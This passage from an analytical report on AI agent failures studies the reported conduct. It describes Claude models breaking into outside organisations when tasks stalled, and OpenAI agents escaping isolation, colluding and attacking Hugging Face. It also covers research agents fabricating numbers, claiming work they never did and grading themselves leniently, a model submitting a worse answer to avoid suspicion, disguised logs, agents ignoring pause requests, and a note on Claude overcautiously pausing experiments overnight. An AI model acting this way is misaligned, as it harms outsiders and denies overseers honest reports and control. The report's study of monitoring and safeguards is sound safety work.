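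Newer models might also do better because they realize they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the more recent Claude models did so much more often. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. The problem may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being in a test influenced a choice in 43% of audit records for the later Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

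The real incidents involved only older models and the research model, so they don't show whether the newest models are safer. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may well be safer, but how much safer is uncertain.

### What was erratic and what was steady

These incidents fit the picture of an erratic agent in several ways. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally wrecked its own exercise. A clear instruction had much less effect within three turns. Mythos 5's stated beliefs swung with the stage of its work and the wording of its condensed history. The research model's decision to stop was mostly luck.

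The direction of the behavior was much more consistent. Every model kept trying to get the flag, and none switched to something unrelated. All four Opus 4.7 runs made the same mistake about the same company. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the project owner was real, and all 15 supported the convenient answer that the owner was simulated. If the models had simply been confused, some of their bad arguments should have supported the owner being real.

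Mythos 5 looks steady in one test and erratic in another when measured by error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variation between runs. If all severely harmful acts count as the same error, it made that error in 82% of runs in Anthropic's simulation, for an error-incoherence of 0.18. In UK AISI's test, it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and the same method gives 0.79. The results probably differ because Anthropic's exercise left no legitimate way to succeed, while some UK runs may never have reached a point where attacking an outsider seemed useful.

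Training probably explains part of the steady tendency. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure on impossible tasks. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it also suspects that models learn to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

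All copies of a model share any fault that comes from training, so the same misleading situation could lead many agents to attack at once. Whether each agent stops might still be random, but if each has only a 5.5% chance of stopping in ten actions, most would continue.

These incidents are therefore better evidence for recklessness and biased reasoning than for the "hot mess" theory. They support the broader claim that an agent can do serious harm without a hidden goal. They also show how steady and erratic faults can combine, since Claude consistently pushed to finish the task but did not reliably stop itself.

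### How far the incidents were from a catastrophe

The damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published anything, so there was plenty of time to step in, but nobody was watching closely enough. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic later found that several of its monitors would have caught most of the incidents, though one of those monitors would probably have missed the break-in by Mythos 5.

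PyPI's automatic removal of the package limited how far the damage spread. The package also seems to have reached only scanners that install new software to inspect it. A malicious change to a program that hospitals or utilities already use could have done much more harm before anyone removed it.

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. That is probably right for deliberate attacks on strangers. But three of the four models targeted outsiders only after their assigned task had stalled, and agents often run into obstacles in ordinary work. The PocketOS agent searched for an access token after a credential mismatch. An agent in a utility's office could respond to a blocked task in the same way, and its workaround might take it into the control network.

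## Unreliable AI research in safety work and laboratories

AI companies want agents to take over more of their research, including alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A wrong result in a research paper can be much harder to notice than Claude's break-ins at outside companies during security tests, which could be seen in the records. If agents get alignment research wrong, a company could release a dangerous model because it believed the model was safe.

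### From a wrong result to a dangerous release

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. The paper argues that the estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the research agents is scheming.

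Some AI safety researchers worry about "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but does not hold up. They argue that the first agents able to do alignment research could cause a disaster without harming anyone directly, if a company relies on their flawed work and wrongly concludes that it can control a far more powerful successor. These researchers consider this more likely than a disaster caused by the first agents scheming, because it only requires companies to carry on much as they do now.

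Unreliable AI research becomes a problem when its conclusions are hard to check. A developer can't safely put a powerful model in charge of something dangerous to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much the results reveal about real use. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work can be judged by whether a number goes up. In ordinary science, experiments and formal methods gradually expose bad ideas. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think about the question and argue. Carlsmith counts much experimental alignment research as ordinary science, but he thinks any overall case that a model is safe will rest partly on conceptual judgment.

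Research is easiest to check in mathematics, where a mathematician or an agent can write a proof in a formal language and run it through a proof checker, a program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. A false proof fails even if it would have convinced every human reviewer, though people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. No program can check in this way whether an honesty test predicts how a model will behave when it has real power.

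A second AI model could review the research, but it may share the first model's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. As with the trading agents, adding more models helps little when their errors are correlated. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

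*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with 0.1–0.3 typically found between human forecasters. Evidence is mixed on whether using a model from another company would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but Ross and colleagues found no significant difference in their trading experiment. Both studies found that more capable models were more alike, so the problem may grow.

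Agents can produce research faster than people can read it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to be under pressure to work quickly. They also expect the errors that remain after training to be the ones people are worst at spotting, because training on human approval rewards work that looks right. Some errors may be unlike any a human would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

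The damage from an error grows as a company relies on more of this work. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty, every later study that uses the measure inherits the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that a company can reach an unsound conclusion by combining studies that are each sound. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten studies, each of which always clears an honest model and clears a scheming one half the time. If all ten clear the model and their errors are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in 4,100. If the ten studies instead depend on the same assumption and so always give the same result, the chance falls only to one in nine.

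Bad research removes a safeguard, but it can lead to catastrophe only if the new model is itself dangerous. If training rarely produces dangerous models, most mistaken assessments will do no harm, and the company may never learn that they were mistaken.

### How often research agents get things wrong

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and listed the requirements for a good follow-up. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent described work it had not done.

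Some of the newest models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and Astra met about 98% of the individual conditions. But Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from a different company regrade 30 of the papers. That model ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the exact failure rate depends heavily on which model grades the papers.

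Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. This looks more like losing track of results than making them up. Automatically searching the files for each number would miss most of these errors, since such a search accepted 87–95% of the misplaced numbers. Agents may still misreport some results knowingly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite another test in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice.

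Agents were also too lenient when they checked their own work in 58 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues inspected. In one, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built a completion checker from the same schedule. The checker reported that all 41 scheduled runs were complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used human graders instead. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. These reviewers rejected both of the AI's papers. The agents managed all the engineering, but they drew broad conclusions from small datasets and drifted from explicit instructions about paper length and how long to explore. Two papers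 are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

AI reviewers also rejected both papers in every one of dozens of rounds and raised many of the flaws that the authors later found, so they did not share the agents' errors. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Agents do far better when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. The top method for each fault also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers had collected human proposals for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best proposal for all seven, though each human got a single attempt and the agents' best method came from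 about 150 attempts.

Published error rates range from 2% to 84%, largely because the tests count different things. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports results from Beel and colleagues and from SciIntegrity-Bench, a set of situations that make honest work difficult. Lee and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, in which agents do machine-learning research.

| Test | What counted as a failure | How often |
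|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues, 2025 | Experiments that failed to run | 5 of 12 |
| Beel and colleagues, 2025 | Papers with wrong or invented numbers | 4 of 7 |
| MLR-Bench, 2025 | Fabricated or invalid results | About 80% of tasks |
| SciIntegrity-Bench, 2026 | Failed or flawed work | 34% of 231 runs |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | At least one breach of integrity conditions | 84% of 135 papers |
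| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Cheating that monitors detected | 2.4% of 1,601 runs |

The last figure covers only deliberate-looking shortcuts that the monitors caught, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, so it is weak evidence about honest mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested each agent only once on each problem, so we can't tell from their results whether an agent would repeat the same error. But six agents failed the integrity check on all 15 problems, which suggests a consistent weakness rather than bad luck.

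### Whether ordinary checking would be enough

Unintended errors should be easier to find than sabotage. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose checks might catch an employee's innocent bugs but not bugs the employee is hiding. An agent that isn't scheming has no reason to falsify its logs, and logs make audits much more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that auditors reached the right verdict 53.7% of the time when they saw only a paper, barely above chance, and 81.5% of the time when they also had records of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed once the system required verification.

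Replication is best at catching errors that vary between runs. If an agent uses the wrong number in one run out of ten, a second run will usually expose the error. If the agent makes the same error every time, repeating the work with the same model won't reveal it, however many times it is repeated. And if a test meant to measure honesty doesn't measure it, even a perfect replication by humans will lead to the wrong conclusion.

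Human science has progressed despite plenty of unreliable work. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a team that tried to replicate 18 published studies involving language models and could not fully reproduce any of those it was able to run. According to Kirgis and colleagues, two committees that judged the same papers for the AI conference NeurIPS disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Science still progresses because later experiments expose mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible ether and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

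Bowkis and colleagues answer that alignment research may not have time for such corrections, because the release of a dangerous model could be what exposes the mistake. This is convincing for a model that could cause a catastrophe soon after release, but less so for weaker models whose failures people can survive and study. Anthropic, for example, withdrew part of its first explanation of Claude's break-ins within about two months.

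A different objection is that slop would also slow AI progress. If agents' ideas for making models more capable are as bad as their ideas for making them safer, no far more powerful successor will appear. But a company can usually measure whether a model has become more capable, so it can discard the bad ideas. Capabilities research could then advance faster than safety research that nobody can score.

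Carlsmith is fairly hopeful despite all this. He would start with experimental research, where people can check the results, and use it to test ways of supervising other research. Researchers could keep recent findings in a specialist field, such as physics, out of a model's training data, then see whether non-specialists can use the model to reach the same findings. This would show whether a supervision method works before a company relies on it to approve a release, although success in physics might not carry over to research on a model's motives.

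### Agents that run laboratory equipment

An agent's mistake in a physical laboratory can do damage directly. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a trial of its Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for agents to operate instruments such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid handlers, which measure and move small amounts of fluid. The standard works with any company's models (Fortune, 2026).

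Each instrument has a driver, software that turns simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature, into instructions for the machine. The driver also produces a reference file for the agent that lists what the instrument measures, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. For long or fast jobs, the agent can write a script that runs on its own.

Early users have mostly given agents routine work. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a DNA-copying reaction and stops it at the right moment. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinates several instruments to measure how a response changes with dose, about three times faster than before. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a company blog post about the trial, reports that this agent discarded one set of results because they fitted the expected curve poorly, then repeated the experiment with a lower top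 dose and accepted the new results on its own. That was reasonable because the first dose range had been too high. But an agent that discarded awkward results without a good reason would make its research look better than it is.

According to noze, Carnegie Mellon also ran the only published test of safe behavior among the early projects. The researchers created six faults, including a missing sample plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is a small sample, since a system that blocked only 61% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of blocking all six. The faults were also equipment problems, so the test did not assess whether a model can recognize a dangerous procedure.

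The drug company Genentech found a weakness in Claude's physical judgment. When bubbles in a protein sample caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the fluid and made more bubbles. It handled the problem properly after staff explained the cause. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight.

Claude was too cautious at QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers. It often stopped to ask for approval before steps it considered even slightly risky, which left some experiments paused all night. The QuEra team preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough.

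### How a laboratory error could become a disaster

Retrying a failed step is harmless with a drop of protein but could be dangerous with chemicals that react strongly. Suppose an agent runs a reaction that gives off heat, overnight and unsupervised:

1. The agent has added an ingredient, but the record of this drops out of its context window.
2. The agent adds the ingredient again. Each addition is within the pump's limit, so the driver allows it.
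3. The mixture produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, and the rising temperature speeds up the reaction.
4. The pressure bursts the vessel, and fire or fumes reach other chemicals nearby.
5. Ventilation, fire suppression and emergency crews fail to contain the damage.

A misplaced number could have the same effect. An agent that reports a result from the wrong experiment could also copy a quantity from the wrong one into its instructions for a pump.

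The danger depends heavily on scale. Doubling every dimension of a vessel increases its volume eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so it becomes harder to cool. A reaction that is safe in a flask can therefore run out of control in a tank. An explosion in an ordinary research laboratory would probably hurt people nearby but fall far short of the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An accident at a large chemical plant could exceed it, as Bhopal did. Anthropic is offering MHS to manufacturers as well as laboratories.

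Even a small biological release can cause widespread harm, because a virus can multiply after it escapes. An agent could mistake a failed sterilization for a successful one, or mislabel a dangerous sample so that staff handle it with too little protection. For this to cause a catastrophe, the laboratory would have to hold something that spreads easily between people, someone would have to catch it, and health authorities would have to fail to contain the outbreak. None of the early MHS projects that Anthropic describes appears to involve dangerous viruses or explosive reactions.

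### Containment that does not depend on the agent

The simplest protection is to keep smaller amounts of dangerous material in the laboratory. If there is never enough of a chemical to wreck more than one bench, no mistake by an agent can cause a bigger explosion. A temperature switch wired directly to a heater can cut the power without any software, and a relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. For biological work, sealed cabinets and filtered exhaust air can contain a spill even if the agent has misjudged the sample.

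The safety limits in an MHS driver are a weaker barrier. They apply even when the agent's judgment is wrong, but they are software, and an agent may have helped to write them. An agent can interview users about their equipment, and the reference file, including the limits, is based on their answers. If a user gives a wrong answer, or the agent records 500 degrees instead of 50, the driver could enforce the wrong limit. Limits on single devices may also miss commands that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as sending two incompatible chemicals to the same vessel. Anthropic had not published the specification when noze checked in late August, so outsiders could not examine how the limits work.

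A fixed script avoids the risk that an agent will forget or drift during a job. At QuEra, Claude wrote a script to restore a laser's frequency, and the script succeeded in 695 of 700 trials with no agent involved. A faulty script will repeat its mistake every time, as Knight Capital's old code did. But engineers can read a script and test it on harmless materials before it controls anything dangerous, which they can't do with a decision an agent hasn't made yet.

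## Agent failures that point one way

The research agents' misplaced numbers looked mostly like honest mistakes, but agents also break rules knowingly. If most of their harmful acts serve the same end, such as getting a good score, "erratic" describes the agents poorly. The evidence for this pattern grew much stronger in 2026.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

The largest public collection of such cases is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which listed 44 by June 2026. In each, an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR (2026) scored every incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception is what it did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence.

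Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An agent in the lowest tier stays within its task, and one in the highest resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the incidents within each tier, although seven of the incidents came from its own system card, the report a company publishes about a new model.

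Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if it had been running.

These numbers are a poor measure of how common deliberate misconduct is, because the catalogue leaves out accidents by design. METR also chose 18 of the incidents as the most interesting from its own tests, which had turned up more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that stayed anonymous. Anthropic's share may be large only because it publishes more. The lack of successful tampering offers limited reassurance, since an agent that had erased the evidence would be less likely to end up in the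 catalogue.

METR collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed internal models and private information. The report concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

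### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated separately from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

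In hundreds of separate runs, agents therefore pursued much the same thing, and it was closely tied to their assignment. Agents that couldn't pass a task honestly were looking for another way to pass it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, some of which may have no solution. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

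Most of the agents worked out the correct answer without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. METR thinks that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their looking for solutions. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so they gained nothing from days of hacking and could have submitted the answers they already had.

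Training probably strengthened the tendency. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages between agents both became more common as the run went on. If these were random slips, there would be no particular reason to expect them to increase.

The agents still did not act like a disciplined conspiracy. Some got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent held back because the attack seemed unauthorized, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Such a large drop is hard to explain if the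 model had a fixed goal, unless it was hiding that goal in that setting.

METR had unusually good access, with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. But its investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the material, even though they said these agents were often unreliable.

The incident also made the most reassuring part of METR's catalogue out of date. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, but always on a small scale.

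### What happened when Anthropic simulated the attack

Anthropic built a simplified version of the incident to test whether its own models would do the same. It made the hacking easy so that the result would depend on a model's willingness rather than its skill. Anthropic gave the model a task it could not complete honestly and warned it explicitly that getting the answer through an unrelated weakness would not count. The model could also find notes from other agents describing how to attack a simulated Hugging Face.

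None of the eight ordinary Claude models, including Opus 4.8, attacked in any run. Anthropic had deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, and that variant attacked in 38% of runs. The extra training is the obvious explanation for the difference.

This is the clearest evidence that training can produce a lasting tendency toward this kind of attack. The error-incoherence score would still be 0.62, meaning that most of this error would count as scatter.

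The error bar on the 38% runs from about 26% to 52%, which suggests a small sample of around 50 runs. If Anthropic ran each ordinary model that many times, any one model's true attack rate could still be as high as about 6%. The simulation also can't show that OpenAI's model became willing to attack in the same way. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of Anthropic's other hacking simulation but never attacked in this one, so a model's recklessness in one setting doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

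### Models that side with the grader

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is a high score will behave identically as long as the scoring is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training.

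They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used single quotation marks:

Gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them

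A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the other one. The researchers had to set the two preferences against each other because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that everyone else likes it too. They also left the preferences out of the prompt, since a model might recognize the test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models favored the grader more as training went on. Their preferences among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less.

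The researchers then used documents about honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
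| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It became mostly honest once it believed that honesty would score well. This is still worrying, because it might stop being honest when there is no grader.

Models that other researchers had trained to reward hack also sided with the grader more than the original models did. On one measure of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

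Changing one belief would not shift an erratic agent's behavior so far in a predictable direction. But the evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of an old model, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The training may affect some models and not others, or the method may have failed on this one. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

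### How training spreads habits that nobody chose

Developers don't have to reward a habit deliberately for it to spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely, can also amplify traits that the reward never targeted. They arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form:

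Change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is how heavily training favors an attempt, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when training tends to favor attempts with more of the trait.

Suppose an agent looks for the scorer's code in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training favors attempts in proportion to their success, the odds of looking for the code grow by half each round, and after 12 rounds the agent does it in more than half of its attempts. Real training is more complicated, but Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models.

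Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a related framework in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test explanations they had mostly argued about in words. The team checked it on several training setups. A separate toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

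Editing a particular test file helps an agent only on tasks that have such a file, but considering what the grader will check helps on nearly all tasks. Training on a wider range of tasks may therefore remove narrow bad habits while strengthening the general habit of working to satisfy the grader.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack follows from incentives like these. Suppose training gives an agent one point for success and takes away two if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose also that cheating works 30% of the time on a task with no honest solution. Cheating then raises the agent's average score whenever the monitor catches fewer than 15% of violations. More training can also make the agent less safe by teaching it to avoid the monitor. Baum's argument is theoretical and doesn't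 establish what OpenAI's training rewarded.

Training does not always make convenient habits more common. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for five Claude models, and the rate stayed flat or fell during training. In Mythos 5's training, the most common form was arguing that the tests wouldn't check something, which is reasoning one would expect training to reward.

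### Whether concealment proves a hidden goal

Reward hacking and scheming can overlap, because an agent may seek a high score to serve a hidden goal. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The second model is a schemer if that purpose is hidden, but the two may behave the same while someone is grading them.

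Concealment alone doesn't show whether a model is a schemer. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to a task's answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A schemer might do that, but so might a model that only wanted to pass, because it would lose the score if it were caught. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had a similar reason for disguising their records, which they thought the scorer would read. They discussed the plan openly in their reasoning.

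A model that always works for the grader while claiming to work for the user falls awkwardly in between. It has a steady aim that nobody gave it and that it doesn't disclose. On a strict reading, that aim is already a hidden goal, and lying to overseers to pursue it is scheming.

How far the aim extends probably matters more for the risk of catastrophe. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a motivation can be as small as wanting every opening bracket in code to have a closing one, and it need not involve a long-term plan. A comment on that essay argues that "fitness-seekers", models that aim to do well in training and tests, would probably want things limited in time and scale, while schemers are about as likely to attempt a takeover as any AI could be. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, however, describes current misconduct as "still somewhat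 incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking, and sets out ways that even fitness-seeking could end with humans losing control.

Even a lasting goal of its own would not necessarily make an agent seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that an agent would pursue power despite almost any harm to others. This is a good objection to arguments that conclude an agent will take over simply because it has a goal.

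Thorstad's evidence that models have such scruples is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it said it would not. But a model's answer to a question about ethics is a poor guide to what it will do during a task. Claude Fable 5, for example, called price-fixing unethical and later considered it anyway.

### One aim pursued by many methods

An agent can be erratic in its methods but steady in its aim, and a measurement may detect only one of these. Suppose an agent attempts an impossible task 100 times. It honestly gives up in 20 runs and cheats in the other 80, using eight different methods ten times each. For these same 100 runs, error-incoherence is 0.2 if researchers count all cheating as one error, and 0.55 if they count each method as a separate error.

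The second way of counting is more useful to an engineer who has to block each method. The first is better for predicting what the agent will do once the engineer has blocked all eight, since an agent determined to pass will probably look for a ninth.

An agent with a steady aim may still make ordinary mistakes. The Hugging Face agents wasted days because they misjudged what the scorer checked. A steady aim could make such mistakes more dangerous, because the agent keeps acting on them.

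### What would change the diagnosis

Researchers can learn more by changing an agent's situation than by reading one transcript, as Anthropic did with Claude's break-ins. The most useful observations would be these:

| Observation | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs from the same point end in unrelated kinds of harm | An erratic agent |
| The methods vary, but nearly all serve the same end | A steady tendency |
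| The misconduct changes with what the agent believes the grader rewards | Reward-seeking |
| The misconduct stops once the agent can give up without penalty | Pressure to finish the task |
| The agent deceives its overseers for the same end across unrelated tasks, even when this lowers its score | A hidden goal |

No single observation is conclusive. A schemer might follow the grader's preferences to avoid suspicion, and could stop misbehaving when it has an easy way to get out of the task. Impossible tasks don't explain all the misbehavior either. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, some agents in UK AISI's tests went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

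The last row is the hardest to explain without a hidden goal, because an agent that cares only about its score has no reason to sacrifice it. The closest public case is the Hugging Face incident, in which some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the group. METR notes that some of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose. But helping other agents pass wouldn't have raised their own scores, and OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks.

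That could be the start of a new shared goal, or it could be drift, with agents picking up whatever the messages around them were about. Researchers could test this by restarting the same agents from just before they volunteered, with the other agents' messages removed. If the agents then stuck to their own tasks, drift would be the better explanation. If they still worked for the group, the case for a hidden goal would be much stronger.

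## Safeguards against erratic agents

A company has to protect its systems before anyone knows whether its agent's next failure will come from forgetfulness, recklessness or a hidden goal. Four safeguards help against an agent whose failures serve no consistent goal: testing it before use, monitoring it for drift, having several checkers review its decisions, and setting hard limits on what it can do.

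### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent finishes n test runs without a serious failure. If its true chance of failing in each run is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This drops to 5% when np reaches about 3, so a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

3/n.

If an agent completes n independent test runs without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses it to set its number of runs. 300 clean runs are enough to show that the failure rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If each run lasts an hour, three million runs take 342 years, or about four months with 1,000 copies working in parallel. If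 the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need about 4.7 million runs to show that the rate is below one in a million.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and colleagues sent to the US government in March, suggests that agents will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable to run critical infrastructure on their own. According to the response, no agent came close at the time. Demonstrating this reliability would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a live power grid.

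Small tests provide very little evidence about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that passes all 520 test prompts. If a tester initially thought the model's failure rate was equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, this result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers that probability only to about 44%.

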